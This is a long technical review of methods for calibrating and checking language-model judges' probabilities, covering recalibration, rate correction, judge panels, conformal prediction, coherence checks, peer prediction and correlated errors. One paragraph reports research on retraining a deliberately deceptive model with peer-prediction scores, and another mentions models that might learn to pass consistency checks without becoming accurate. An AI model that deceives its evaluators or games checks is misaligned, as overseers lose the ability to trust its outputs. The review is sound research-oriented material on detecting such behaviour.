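The office may have plenty of results for water projects and none for schools. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a correction fitted in one field works in another. Their judges estimated the probability that a small model's answer was correct in eight fields, including mathematics, code and summarization. The table covers eight small open judges and 448 combinations of judge, original field and new field. A correction counted as harmful if its Brier score was worse than that of the uncorrected probabilities.

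| Correction | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Share of cases with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 24 cases from another field | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt | 24 cases from another field | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic | 24 cases from another field | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature | 16 cases from the new field | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | 16 cases from the new field | −0.136 | 12% |

Correcting the judges with 16 cases from the same field worked better than using 24 from a different one. Temperature scaling transferred best between fields, probably because these judges were so overconfident. Their average Brier score before correction was 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, so almost any correction that moved their answers towards 50% would have helped. Platt scaling also carries over the first field's base rate, which may be wrong for the second. In a fifth of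 the fits, its slope was practically zero, so it gave nearly every answer the same probability.

Correction helped better judges less and was more likely to harm them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.232 before correction. Platt scaling fitted on cases from another field worsened the score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 cases from the new field improved it by the same amount. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from one judge and each test used only 24 cases.

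The difference in how often the outcome occurred in the two fields was a poor guide to whether Platt scaling would help, so close rates are not a good reason to trust the formula. The difference had a correlation of 0.25 with the change in Brier score, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and the correlation was 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new field without labels from it or some assumption about it. For example, suppose the judge gives every school project the same probability. The true success rate could be 25% or 75%, and the files and the judge's answers would be identical either way. Any number the office chooses will be at least 25 points off in one of the two cases.

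### Correcting a rate instead of single cases

Sometimes the office needs only an overall rate, such as how many of a thousand old projects met their goals. The judge reads each file and passes or fails the project. *Sensitivity* is the share of real successes that it passes, and *specificity* is the share of real failures that it fails. If the true success rate is $\theta$, the share it passes is

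$$p=\theta\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity}),$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

Suppose the judge passes 30% of all projects, including 90% of those that actually succeed (a sensitivity of 0.9) and 20% of those that fail (a specificity of 0.8). The corrected success rate is $(0.3-0.2)/(0.9-0.2)=0.1/0.7\approx14\%$, less than half the raw figure. In a set of 1,000 projects, the judge would pass about 129 of the 143 successes and about 171 of the 857 failures, for a total of 300.

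Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for disease screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and show that it assumes the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the labelled cases and the new ones. The base rate may differ between the two, so the office could label equal numbers of successes and failures, as long as each group is typical of its kind.

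The corrected rate can still be imprecise. If the office estimates specificity from 50 failed projects, that estimate has a standard error of about 6 points, which adds an error of about 7 points to the corrected 14%. The office could instead have people label a random sample and use its success rate directly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be for the corrected estimate to vary less than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, none of the judges they tested was accurate enough.

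### When the correction reverses a comparison

The denominator of the formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's $J$ and measures how well the judge separates successes from failures. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes successes and failures equally often. Because the formula divides by $J$, an error of 2 percentage points in the pass rate becomes an error of 10 percentage points in the result when $J=0.2$.

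Comparing models adds another risk. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used two judges to compare how accurately two older models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in points.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
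| Formula with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Formula with error rates for each model | −0.2 (−64 to +53) | −6.6 (−64 to +35) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The second row uses one set of labelled answers to estimate the judge's error rates for both models, which reduces the corrected gap to the raw gap divided by $J$. Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers, so a raw gap of $-12.7$ became $-12.7/0.38\approx-33$. Dividing by a $J$ between 0 and 1 enlarges the gap without changing its sign, so if the raw comparison favours the wrong model, the corrected one favours it by more. The 95% intervals for both shared estimates excluded zero, so the wrong conclusion would have looked well established.

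The judges' error rates differed between the two models' answers. Mistral Large's $J$ was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, and the other judge showed a similar difference. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but left ranges too wide to be useful. Checking for a difference in $J$ helps but isn't enough. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, the data showed no clear difference in $J$, yet the correction that assumed shared error rates still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind with high confidence.

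PPI++, the method in the last row, starts from the success rate among the labelled cases and uses the judge only for an adjustment:

$$\hat\theta=\bar y_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}}-\hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Suppose 12% of the office's labelled projects succeeded, and the judge passed 28% of those projects and 30% of the whole archive. With $\lambda=0.4$, roughly the best value for the judge in the earlier example, the estimate is $12\%+0.4\times(30\%-28\%)=12.8\%$. As the judge gets worse, the best $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, so the estimate moves towards the success rate in the human labels instead of becoming unstable. The labelled projects must be a fair sample of the archive, and a comparison needs labelled cases from each group. In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but greatly exaggerated its lead. Fiedler concludes that all the estimates are doubtful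 when the judge is this weak.

### Combining several judges

The office could also ask several models and combine their verdicts. If judge $k$ is right with probability $a_k$ on successes and failures alike, and the judges' errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\prod_k\left(\frac{a_k}{1-a_k}\right)^{v_k},$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate and $v_k$ is 1 for a vote of success and −1 for a vote of failure. Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time and votes for success, while another is right only 30% of the time and votes for failure. The second judge is wrong so often that its vote counts in the project's favour. At a base rate of 50%, the odds are $4\times\tfrac{0.7}{0.3}\approx9.3$, or a 90% chance of success. At a base rate of 10%, the same votes give 51%.

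*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues that evaluators should keep weak judges instead of selecting the most accurate ones. In theory, an extra judge can't worsen the best achievable Brier or logarithmic score, because an ideal formula could give it no weight. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, and only a judge at exactly 50% adds nothing.

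That result assumes we already know how reliable each judge is and how their errors are related. Real judges share many of their mistakes. If two copies of an 80% judge were treated as independent, they would produce odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, although the second copy adds no information. In Li's own results before recalibration, selecting the best judges worked better than using them all. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons with known answers, the five most accurate judges together reached 79.3% accuracy, against 73.9% for all 38.

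After recalibration, the full panel scored better than the top five on all four of Li's test sets. These results are hard to trust, because a formula that used only the share of votes raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 70% to 100%. A formula that simple could hardly correct every mistake unless nearly all the correct answers had the same code in the data, in which case it could learn to give that answer every time. For now, the theory is a good reason to test a weak judge before discarding it. It is still unknown whether a larger panel helps an office with a hundred labelled projects.

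### Learning from crowd forecasts

A single outcome provides very little information for fitting a recalibration formula. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) supplements outcomes with the forecasts people made beforehand. Its Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator is a small language model that takes a question and another model's forecast and returns a distribution over possible probabilities. The distribution's average is the corrected forecast, and its width shows how uncertain that forecast is.

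The calibrator can't learn how wide a distribution should be from outcomes alone. The average is the only part of a distribution that affects its logarithmic score, so two distributions with a mean of 60% get the same score whatever happens, even if one has a standard deviation of 7 points and the other 20. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of forecasts on Metaculus, or the spread of prices over time on Polymarket. The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on 1,614 later questions.

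| Forecast | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 |
| Calibrator, outcomes only | 0.128 | 0.036 | 0.732 |
| Calibrator, outcomes and crowd | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 |
| Human crowd | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.958 |

Most of the improvement in the Brier score came from correcting overconfidence, and Platt scaling did this almost as well as the calibrator. The calibrator could also improve the ranking of the forecasts, because it takes the question as input and can correct two forecasts of 70% differently. The comparison with the crowd is probably unfair to the models, since the market prices continued to reflect new information until trading closed.

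The calibrator had a clearer advantage on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market not used in training. For the model Qwen3-32B, Platt scaling raised the ECE from 0.097 to 0.148 and isotonic regression to 0.141, while the calibrator lowered it to 0.059. Reading the question apparently helped the correction work on a new platform, although Kalshi's questions resemble those on the other platforms. A funding office has no crowd forecasting its projects, but it could record its reviewers' individual estimates before the results come in.

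### Training judges on disagreement

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses labels that people dispute by training two small judges to estimate what share of people would prefer one answer to another. One method used 5,000 pairs of answers with ten labels each and taught the judge to write the observed share. The other used 50,000 pairs with a single label each and rewarded the judge with a Brier score. A judge can learn the share from single labels because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means the judge earns the best average reward by stating the true share.

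The second method worked better. For the judge based on Qwen-2.5-7B, it reduced the mean squared error in the estimated share from 0.178 to 0.089, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.117. After training, 90% of verdicts stayed the same when the two answers swapped places, up from 65%. For the Gemma-2-9B judge, however, temperature scaling gave a slightly lower ECE than training did, 0.083 against 0.088. Li, Li and colleagues attribute the second method's success to its greater variety of pairs, but the two methods also trained the judges differently, so the experiment doesn't show that money is better spent on single labels.

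The more serious problem is that the labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model playing randomly chosen personas. The judges learned the spread of that model's answers, which may differ from the spread among people. On 1,000 comparisons labelled by three people each, the trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority 73% of the time and GPT-4 66%. This is encouraging, but agreement with the majority does not show whether the judge can tell a 60–40 split from a 90–10 one.

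### Guaranteed error rates and abstention

*Conformal prediction* gives the office a set of possible results instead of a corrected probability, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the true result. Li describes split conformal prediction, which starts with $n$ labelled cases that played no part in fitting the judge or its correction. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability the judge gave to the actual result, so surprising results have high scores. For an error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. The set for a new case contains every result whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

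With 99 finished projects and a permitted error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes any result with a probability of at least 0.3. A project rated 85% likely to succeed gets the set "success". A project rated 60% likely to succeed gets both "success" and "failure", because failure has a probability of 40%. The office can treat this as an abstention and send the file to a person.

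The guarantee holds even if the judge is poorly calibrated. If the new project comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any position among the 100, so the chance that it falls within the first 90 is at least 90%. With a poor judge, the method returns both results more often. The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the new project could trade places with any labelled one without changing the probabilities. This assumption fails if the labelled projects date from before a recession and the new ones from after it.

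The 90% is an average over all new cases and over repeated samples of labelled ones, so it isn't guaranteed for each kind of case. Suppose the judge gives every project a 10% chance of success, and nine of the 99 labelled projects succeeded. The method will return "failure" for every new project. This answer is right about 90% of the time, as guaranteed, but wrong for every project that succeeds.

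The guarantee also applies to all cases together, not separately to those where the judge gives a definite answer. If the prediction sets for 50 of 100 new projects contain both possible results, those 50 sets can't be wrong. All ten permitted errors could then fall on the other 50, making 20% of the definite answers wrong.

An office that cares mainly about the definite answers can measure their error rate. It fixes a rule in advance, such as accepting only probabilities above 90% or below 10%, and counts the mistakes among labelled projects that meet the rule. If it finds no mistakes in thirty such projects, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 10%. Lee and colleagues found that MedJev's accuracy on medical questions generally rose as its answers were limited to those with higher confidence.

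### Whose outcomes are known

All these methods need outcomes, or people's labels, from cases like the target, and an archive may not contain them. The funding office knows how its funded projects turned out, but not what the rejected ones would have achieved with funding. If its reviewers rejected applications for weaknesses that the files don't record, a formula fitted to funded projects will be too optimistic about new applicants. The office could fund a few borderline applications by lottery and follow their results, but it would have to wait for those projects to finish. An insurer has no results to fit a formula to if it wants to estimate the probability of a successful attack of a kind nobody has tried.

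## Testing probabilities when the outcome is not known

The insurer has no past results for the new kind of attack, and other outcomes are known too late to be useful. If the funding office pays for a water pump today, nobody will know until 2050 whether it lasted that long. Reviewers may also never agree on whether a project succeeded, which leaves no settled result to score a probability against.

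Calibration and Brier scores can't be calculated without known outcomes, but some errors can be found without knowing the outcome. If a judge's probabilities contradict each other, at least one of them must be wrong. A tester can also compare the judge's answers with those of other judges. Neither test can show that a probability is right, because wrong probabilities can be consistent with each other and judges can make the same mistake.

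### The Dutch book

Suppose the office asks a judge, in separate conversations, whether the pump will still work in 2050 and whether it will have failed by then. The judge answers 0.6 and 0.5, although exactly one of these must happen. We can treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs. Anyone who buys both tickets pays 1.10 and gets back 1, losing 0.10 whatever happens to the pump. If the prices added up to 0.90, anyone who sold both would lose 0.10.

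A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that a set of probabilities permits no Dutch book exactly when it is *coherent*, meaning that it follows the rules of probability.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the guaranteed profit to measure incoherence. Let $p_i$ be the stated probability of event $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ occurs in possible outcome $j$ and 0 if it does not. An opponent bets an amount $b_i$ on each event, with negative amounts for bets against it. The measure is the largest profit the opponent can guarantee per unit staked:

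$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)$$

With the pump, the opponent bets half a unit against each event and gains 0.05 either way. This gain equals the size of the smallest adjustment that makes the probabilities coherent. Here, that adjustment lowers each probability by 0.05, from 0.60 and 0.50 to 0.55 and 0.45.

A judge's probabilities can be coherent without being informative. A judge that answers 50% to every yes/no question gives the pump a 0.5 chance of lasting and a 0.5 chance of failing, which add up to 1 but give the office no information about the pump. A judge can also be coherent while being certain of something absurd, such as every share price rising by exactly 150%.

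### Ten consistency checks

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They took 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 that a program wrote from news articles, all with known answers. From these they built sets of logically related questions, such as whether an event will happen and whether it will not. They asked eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each question separately, with and without written reasoning.

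Their main score is also a guaranteed profit, but against a market whose payments follow the logarithmic score. For an event with probability $p$ and its negation with probability $q$, it is

$$-2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right).$$

This measure is zero when $p+q=1$. For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, it is 0.010, the threshold at which Paleka and colleagues count a violation. For 0.89 and 0.01, whose sum also differs from 1 by 0.10, it is 0.057, because the measure gives the same gap more weight when probabilities are near 0 or 1.

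The table lists all ten checks. The last two columns give the correlation, across forecasters, between the size of a forecaster's violations and its Brier score. A high value means the less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Rule | Does 50% on everything pass? | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
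| Rewording | Same event, same probability | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | P(A and B) lies within limits set by P(A) and P(B) | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) lies within limits set by P(A) and P(B) | Yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
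| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two-step conditional | The same rule for three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the chance of each | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks predicted accuracy best. If a judge gives a 0.5 chance that the office will pay for repairs and a 0.8 chance that the pump will last if the office pays, it must give a 0.4 chance of both, and it fails the check if it answers 0.3. Negation, the simplest check, predicted accuracy fairly well on one set of questions, but on the other, judges that did better on the check tended to be less accurate.

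Hedging may explain part of this pattern. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and three other early models about pairs of events and found errors like those people make, consistent with every answer being pulled towards 50%. Suppose a judge moves each probability a fifth of the way to 50%. It turns 0.3 and 0.7 into 0.34 and 0.66, which still add up to 1, so the negation check doesn't detect the hedging. But if A has a probability of 0.3, "B but not A" has 0.2 and "A or B" has 0.5, the judge answers 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The first two answers should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.60. Hedging can't explain the whole table, because the "but" check also detects it and had a correlation of only 0.20 on the platform questions.

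The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Good models tend to be good at many things, so almost any test of ability will predict accuracy to some extent. Error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks together. A second way of scoring violations, based on how much simulated forecasts would vary by chance, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The 0.92 for the conditional check is the best of ten results on a small group of forecasters, so it probably overstates how well the check would do on others. All these figures compare forecasters rather than individual forecasts, so they can help an office choose a judge but can't show whether the judge's 60% for the pump is right.

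### Why repairs often fail

If inconsistent forecasters are less accurate, removing the inconsistencies might make their forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusts the answers until they satisfy a chosen rule. The adjusted forecasts violated that rule less, but they did not reliably do better on other consistency checks or become more accurate.

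Some inconsistency remained even on the chosen rule. Suppose the model gives a question a probability of 0.5, a rewording of it 0.6, and a rewording of that rewording 0.7. The program compares each question with one new rewording, so it returns about 0.55 for the original and 0.65 for the first rewording, which still differ.

When forecasts break a rule of probability, the violation also doesn't show which forecast is wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a 40% chance to a candidate winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance to the same candidate winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent answer is 45% for both. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this change improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the change makes it wrong.

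Even in that second case, the total squared error fell from 0.040 to 0.025. A repair that moves a set of forecasts to the nearest coherent set always reduces this total, because the true probabilities are coherent. But the forecast for the one question the office cares about may not improve, because the whole reduction may come from the related questions invented for the test.

Other ways of making probabilities consistent lack even this guarantee. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked the small model Gemma 2 9B for the probabilities of 1,728 dice events and their complements. The sum of the two answers differed from 1 by 0.13 on average. Dividing each answer by the sum of the pair almost eliminated the incoherence, but the mean squared error rose slightly, from 0.060 to 0.065. Division can change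 a forecast a lot, for example by turning 0.02 and 0.50 into 0.04 and 0.96, when the nearest pair that sums to 1 is 0.26 and 0.74.

Yuan and colleagues had more success by using the reasoning behind each forecast. Their forecaster was GPT-5.1 with a news search. The probabilities it gave to a question and its negation should add up to 100%, but the total was typically off by about 22 percentage points. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, to read the forecasts and explanations for a group of related questions and revise every probability. The table gives the change relative to the original forecasts on 1,587 later questions; negative numbers are better.

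| Method | Brier score | Probabilities that should add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model that reconciles the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Platt scaling | +1.7% | +28% |

The untrained model removed every consistency violation but made the forecasts worse, so perfect consistency is not evidence that a repair has helped. Without the explanations, the trained model improved the Brier score by only 2.7%. Its training also rewarded accuracy on questions with known answers, so some of the improvement may come from learning from outcomes, which an insurer with no past attacks can't do.

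Training a model on forecasting outcomes can also make its probabilities more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way had 15% smaller violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks, although it got worse at negation. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes penalizing incoherence directly during training. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained with such a penalty might learn to pass the checks without becoming more accurate, as their own repaired forecaster did.

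### Separate conversations and shared ones

Newer models still give inconsistent probabilities when they answer related questions in separate conversations. Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and the older Qwen2.5-32B for Dutch books on questions about future events. They used ten scenarios for each of three rules, which covered negation, rewording, and thresholds that get harder to reach. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

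Some of the contradictions were large. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. It gave an 80% chance that Russia would control at least 75% of the Donbass region, but only a 60% chance that it would control at least 70%. It gave a 3% chance of "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures".

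The violation rates exaggerate the problem because even a tiny difference counted as a violation. Filbry and colleagues sampled each answer with some randomness, so asking the same question twice could have produced a violation. Each threshold scenario had six questions and failed if a single pair of answers was in the wrong order. One rewording also changed the meaning, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

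It is also easy to read too much into good results within one conversation. After answering 35%, a model can subtract that number from 100% when asked for the probability of the opposite outcome. The two answers then agree whether or not 35% was sensible. An office that needs several related probabilities for one calculation should ask for them together, but to test whether a judge's estimates about the pump are stable, it should ask for each in a separate conversation.

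Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with a measure that accounts for the size of contradictions. They showed each model 60 days of a share's returns and asked, in separate conversations, for the probabilities of 14 related events on the next trading day. For example, the chance of a small fall plus the chance of a small rise should equal the chance of a small move in either direction. In one case a model gave 0.40, 0.38 and 0.82 for these three chances, which an opponent could exploit for a sure profit of 0.011 per unit staked.

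The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Changes of about 0.2 percentage points were enough to make a typical set of gpt-oss-120b's probabilities coherent, while some of Mistral Small 3.2's had to move by 20 points. Brier scores, which measure accuracy, varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranked the models in a very similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence also separated the models more clearly, with statistically significant differences between 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with only 32 for accuracy.

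That precision helps only if coherence continues to predict accuracy. The 0.91 comes from one kind of question, and some of the models may have seen the share prices in training, which would have made them both more coherent and more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar also asked gpt-oss-120b about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was 0.007 to 0.008, more than three times the next-day figure. The check works on distant questions, but nobody can test until 2035 whether the more coherent ten-year forecasts were more accurate.

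Random variation explains little of gpt-oss-120b's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in five runs. The prompt mattered more:

- Asking about all 14 events at once brought the profit down almost to the level of rounding error. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models were likewise highly consistent across the possible outcomes of a single event.
- Supplying the counts of past returns made the answers more coherent, but telling the model to count them itself and then apply judgment made them much less so.
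- A company headline increased incoherence, although it gave the model more information.
- Irrelevant notes could increase it tenfold. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" had a significant effect, and one of the largest came from a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

Anchoring on a number such as 70% can make estimates incoherent by shifting them all in the same direction. If it raises the estimates for both an event and its negation, their sum rises above 1. The office can use this to look for anchoring in forecasts for 2050 without waiting for the outcomes.

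### Scoring answers against other answers

Coherence checks can't distinguish an informed judge from an uninformed one whose probabilities are consistent. *Peer prediction* tries to tell them apart by scoring each judge on how much its answer helps predict the other judges' answers.

Paying judges to agree with each other doesn't work. Suppose 10% of projects succeed, and each judge reads a different site report. A report is favourable for 60% of the projects that will succeed and for 10% of those that will fail. By Bayes' rule, a judge with a favourable report should say 40%, and one with an unfavourable report should say about 5%. For a judge with a favourable report, the chance that the next judge also has one is 30%, so the next judge's expected answer is $0.3\times40\%+0.7\times5\%\approx15\%$. A judge paid for closeness to that answer does best by saying 15% instead of 40%, which hides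 most of what it learned from its report.

Peer prediction pays instead for improving a forecast of the other judge's answer. If $A_s$ is the answer being scored and $A_t$ is the other judge's answer, the score is

$$\ln P(A_t\mid A_s)-\ln P(A_t).$$

In the example, a judge has a 15% chance of reading a favourable report before any announcements, and a 30% chance once another judge has announced a favourable one. A judge that honestly announces a favourable report expects a score of $0.3\ln\tfrac{0.30}{0.15}+0.7\ln\tfrac{0.70}{0.85}\approx0.07$. If it instead calls the report unfavourable, it expects about −0.04. The judge therefore expects a higher score for honesty, and the office never has to learn whether the project succeeded.

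Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied this to language models. A third model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer with and without seeing another's. They prove that answering honestly is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can gain by being the only one to lie, and that no other equilibrium gives higher rewards. The proof assumes that all the models start from the same beliefs about how answers are related. An approximate version holds even if the models' starting beliefs differ, as long as the group is large and varied enough.

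In the peer prediction experiments, the expert could be far weaker than the models it scored. Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive on peer prediction scores restored most of its lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. An ordinary model judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, whereas peer prediction worked well with size differences of more than 100 times. These experiments tested whether models gave true answers to questions, so they don't show that peer prediction can detect when a model gives a probability of 60% that should have been 40%.

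The proof also has limited relevance to an off-the-shelf judge. A scoring rule can encourage honesty only if the model is trained on the score or reasons about how to raise it. If the office merely calculates peer scores for answers it has already collected, those scores measure how informative the answers are about each other.

In the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses it as a training reward for language models. According to the study, honesty loses its advantage when everyone already knows how common each answer is, or when respondents give the same answer for different reasons. In one training group, the answers had all collapsed onto a single option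 but the predictions had not, so the group received a large reward.

### Markets that settle themselves

An ordinary prediction market pays out when the outcome is known. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes one that never needs the outcome. Participants state a probability one after another, each seeing all earlier answers. After each answer, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. The last answer is then used in place of the outcome, because the last participant had the most information.

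Let $r$ be the final probability, $q_t$ the participant's own and $q_{t-1}$ the one before it. The payment is

$$r\ln\frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q_t}{1-q_{t-1}}.$$

A participant who moves the pump's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 earns about 0.06 if the market closes at 0.7 and loses about 0.02 if it closes at 0.5. The last few participants receive a flat fee because they answer too close to the end for the final answer to be a fair test of theirs. To score 20 answers on average and pay five flat fees, the office would set the chance of closing at 1 in 25.

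The delay before the final answer makes honesty worthwhile, because one false answer has little influence on the final number after enough other people have added their own evidence. Without the delay, a participant might exaggerate to mislead whoever answers next. In the site-report example, an honest judge that estimates 40% expects later answers to average 40% too, because later judges will see its answer and adjust for their own reports. It therefore has no reason to lower its answer to 15%.

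The proof that honesty is an equilibrium needs five assumptions:

- Participants are rational, don't mind risk, and know this about each other.
- They share the same starting beliefs.
- Different evidence always leads to different probabilities, so that others can infer the evidence from the answer.
- Once the true outcome is fixed, one participant's evidence says nothing about another's.
- Everyone's evidence is at least slightly informative and never conclusive.

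Everyone repeating the same number is also an equilibrium, but it pays nothing, because nobody improves on the previous answer.

Srinivasan and colleagues did not test their market on people or language models. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of such methods, casts doubt on the evidence for a simpler version, an ordinary market that pays out at its final prices. In one case, researchers ran a market on whether psychology experiments would replicate and paid out at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market's predictions were right for 75% of the experiments. But the participants had expected real results to settle their bets, so the case doesn't show how people behave when they know that only the final prices will determine their payouts.

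### When judges share their errors

Language models are likely to violate the assumption that each participant has separate evidence, because they learn from much of the same text and may all repeat the same mistake. Suppose three judges in the site-report example each announce a favourable report. If the reports are independent, the odds are $\tfrac19\times6^3=24$ to 1, a probability of 96%. If all three judges have read the same report, the right answer is still 40%. A market that treats the three announcements as independent would close near 96%, and the judges who moved it there would receive good scores.

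Peer prediction can reward a shared error more than a correct answer. If most models give the same false answer, repeating it helps to predict the other models' answers, while a correct answer may not.

Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on several collections of questions, one of which covered 349 models. When two models were both wrong, they frequently chose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

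Voting doesn't remove such errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell from the votes which one.

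Models' high confidence in a shared answer may not indicate that it is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were both highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. With 46 questions and only 12 shared wrong answers in one comparison, the study could not establish that the models agreed more often than chance would predict.

A group of judges provides less information when their errors are correlated than when they are independent. If five equally accurate judges have errors with a correlation of 0.75 with each other, their average is only as precise as that of 1.25 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1.33.

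*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to make the same mistakes. It also found that no fixed rule it tested works best for every pattern of shared errors, so a user first has to measure the pattern on cases with known results. The funding office can count how often its judges were wrong in the same direction on finished projects. The insurer can do this only for older kinds of attack, and would have to assume that its judges' errors about the new kind follow the same pattern.

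## Language models in place of expert panels on risk

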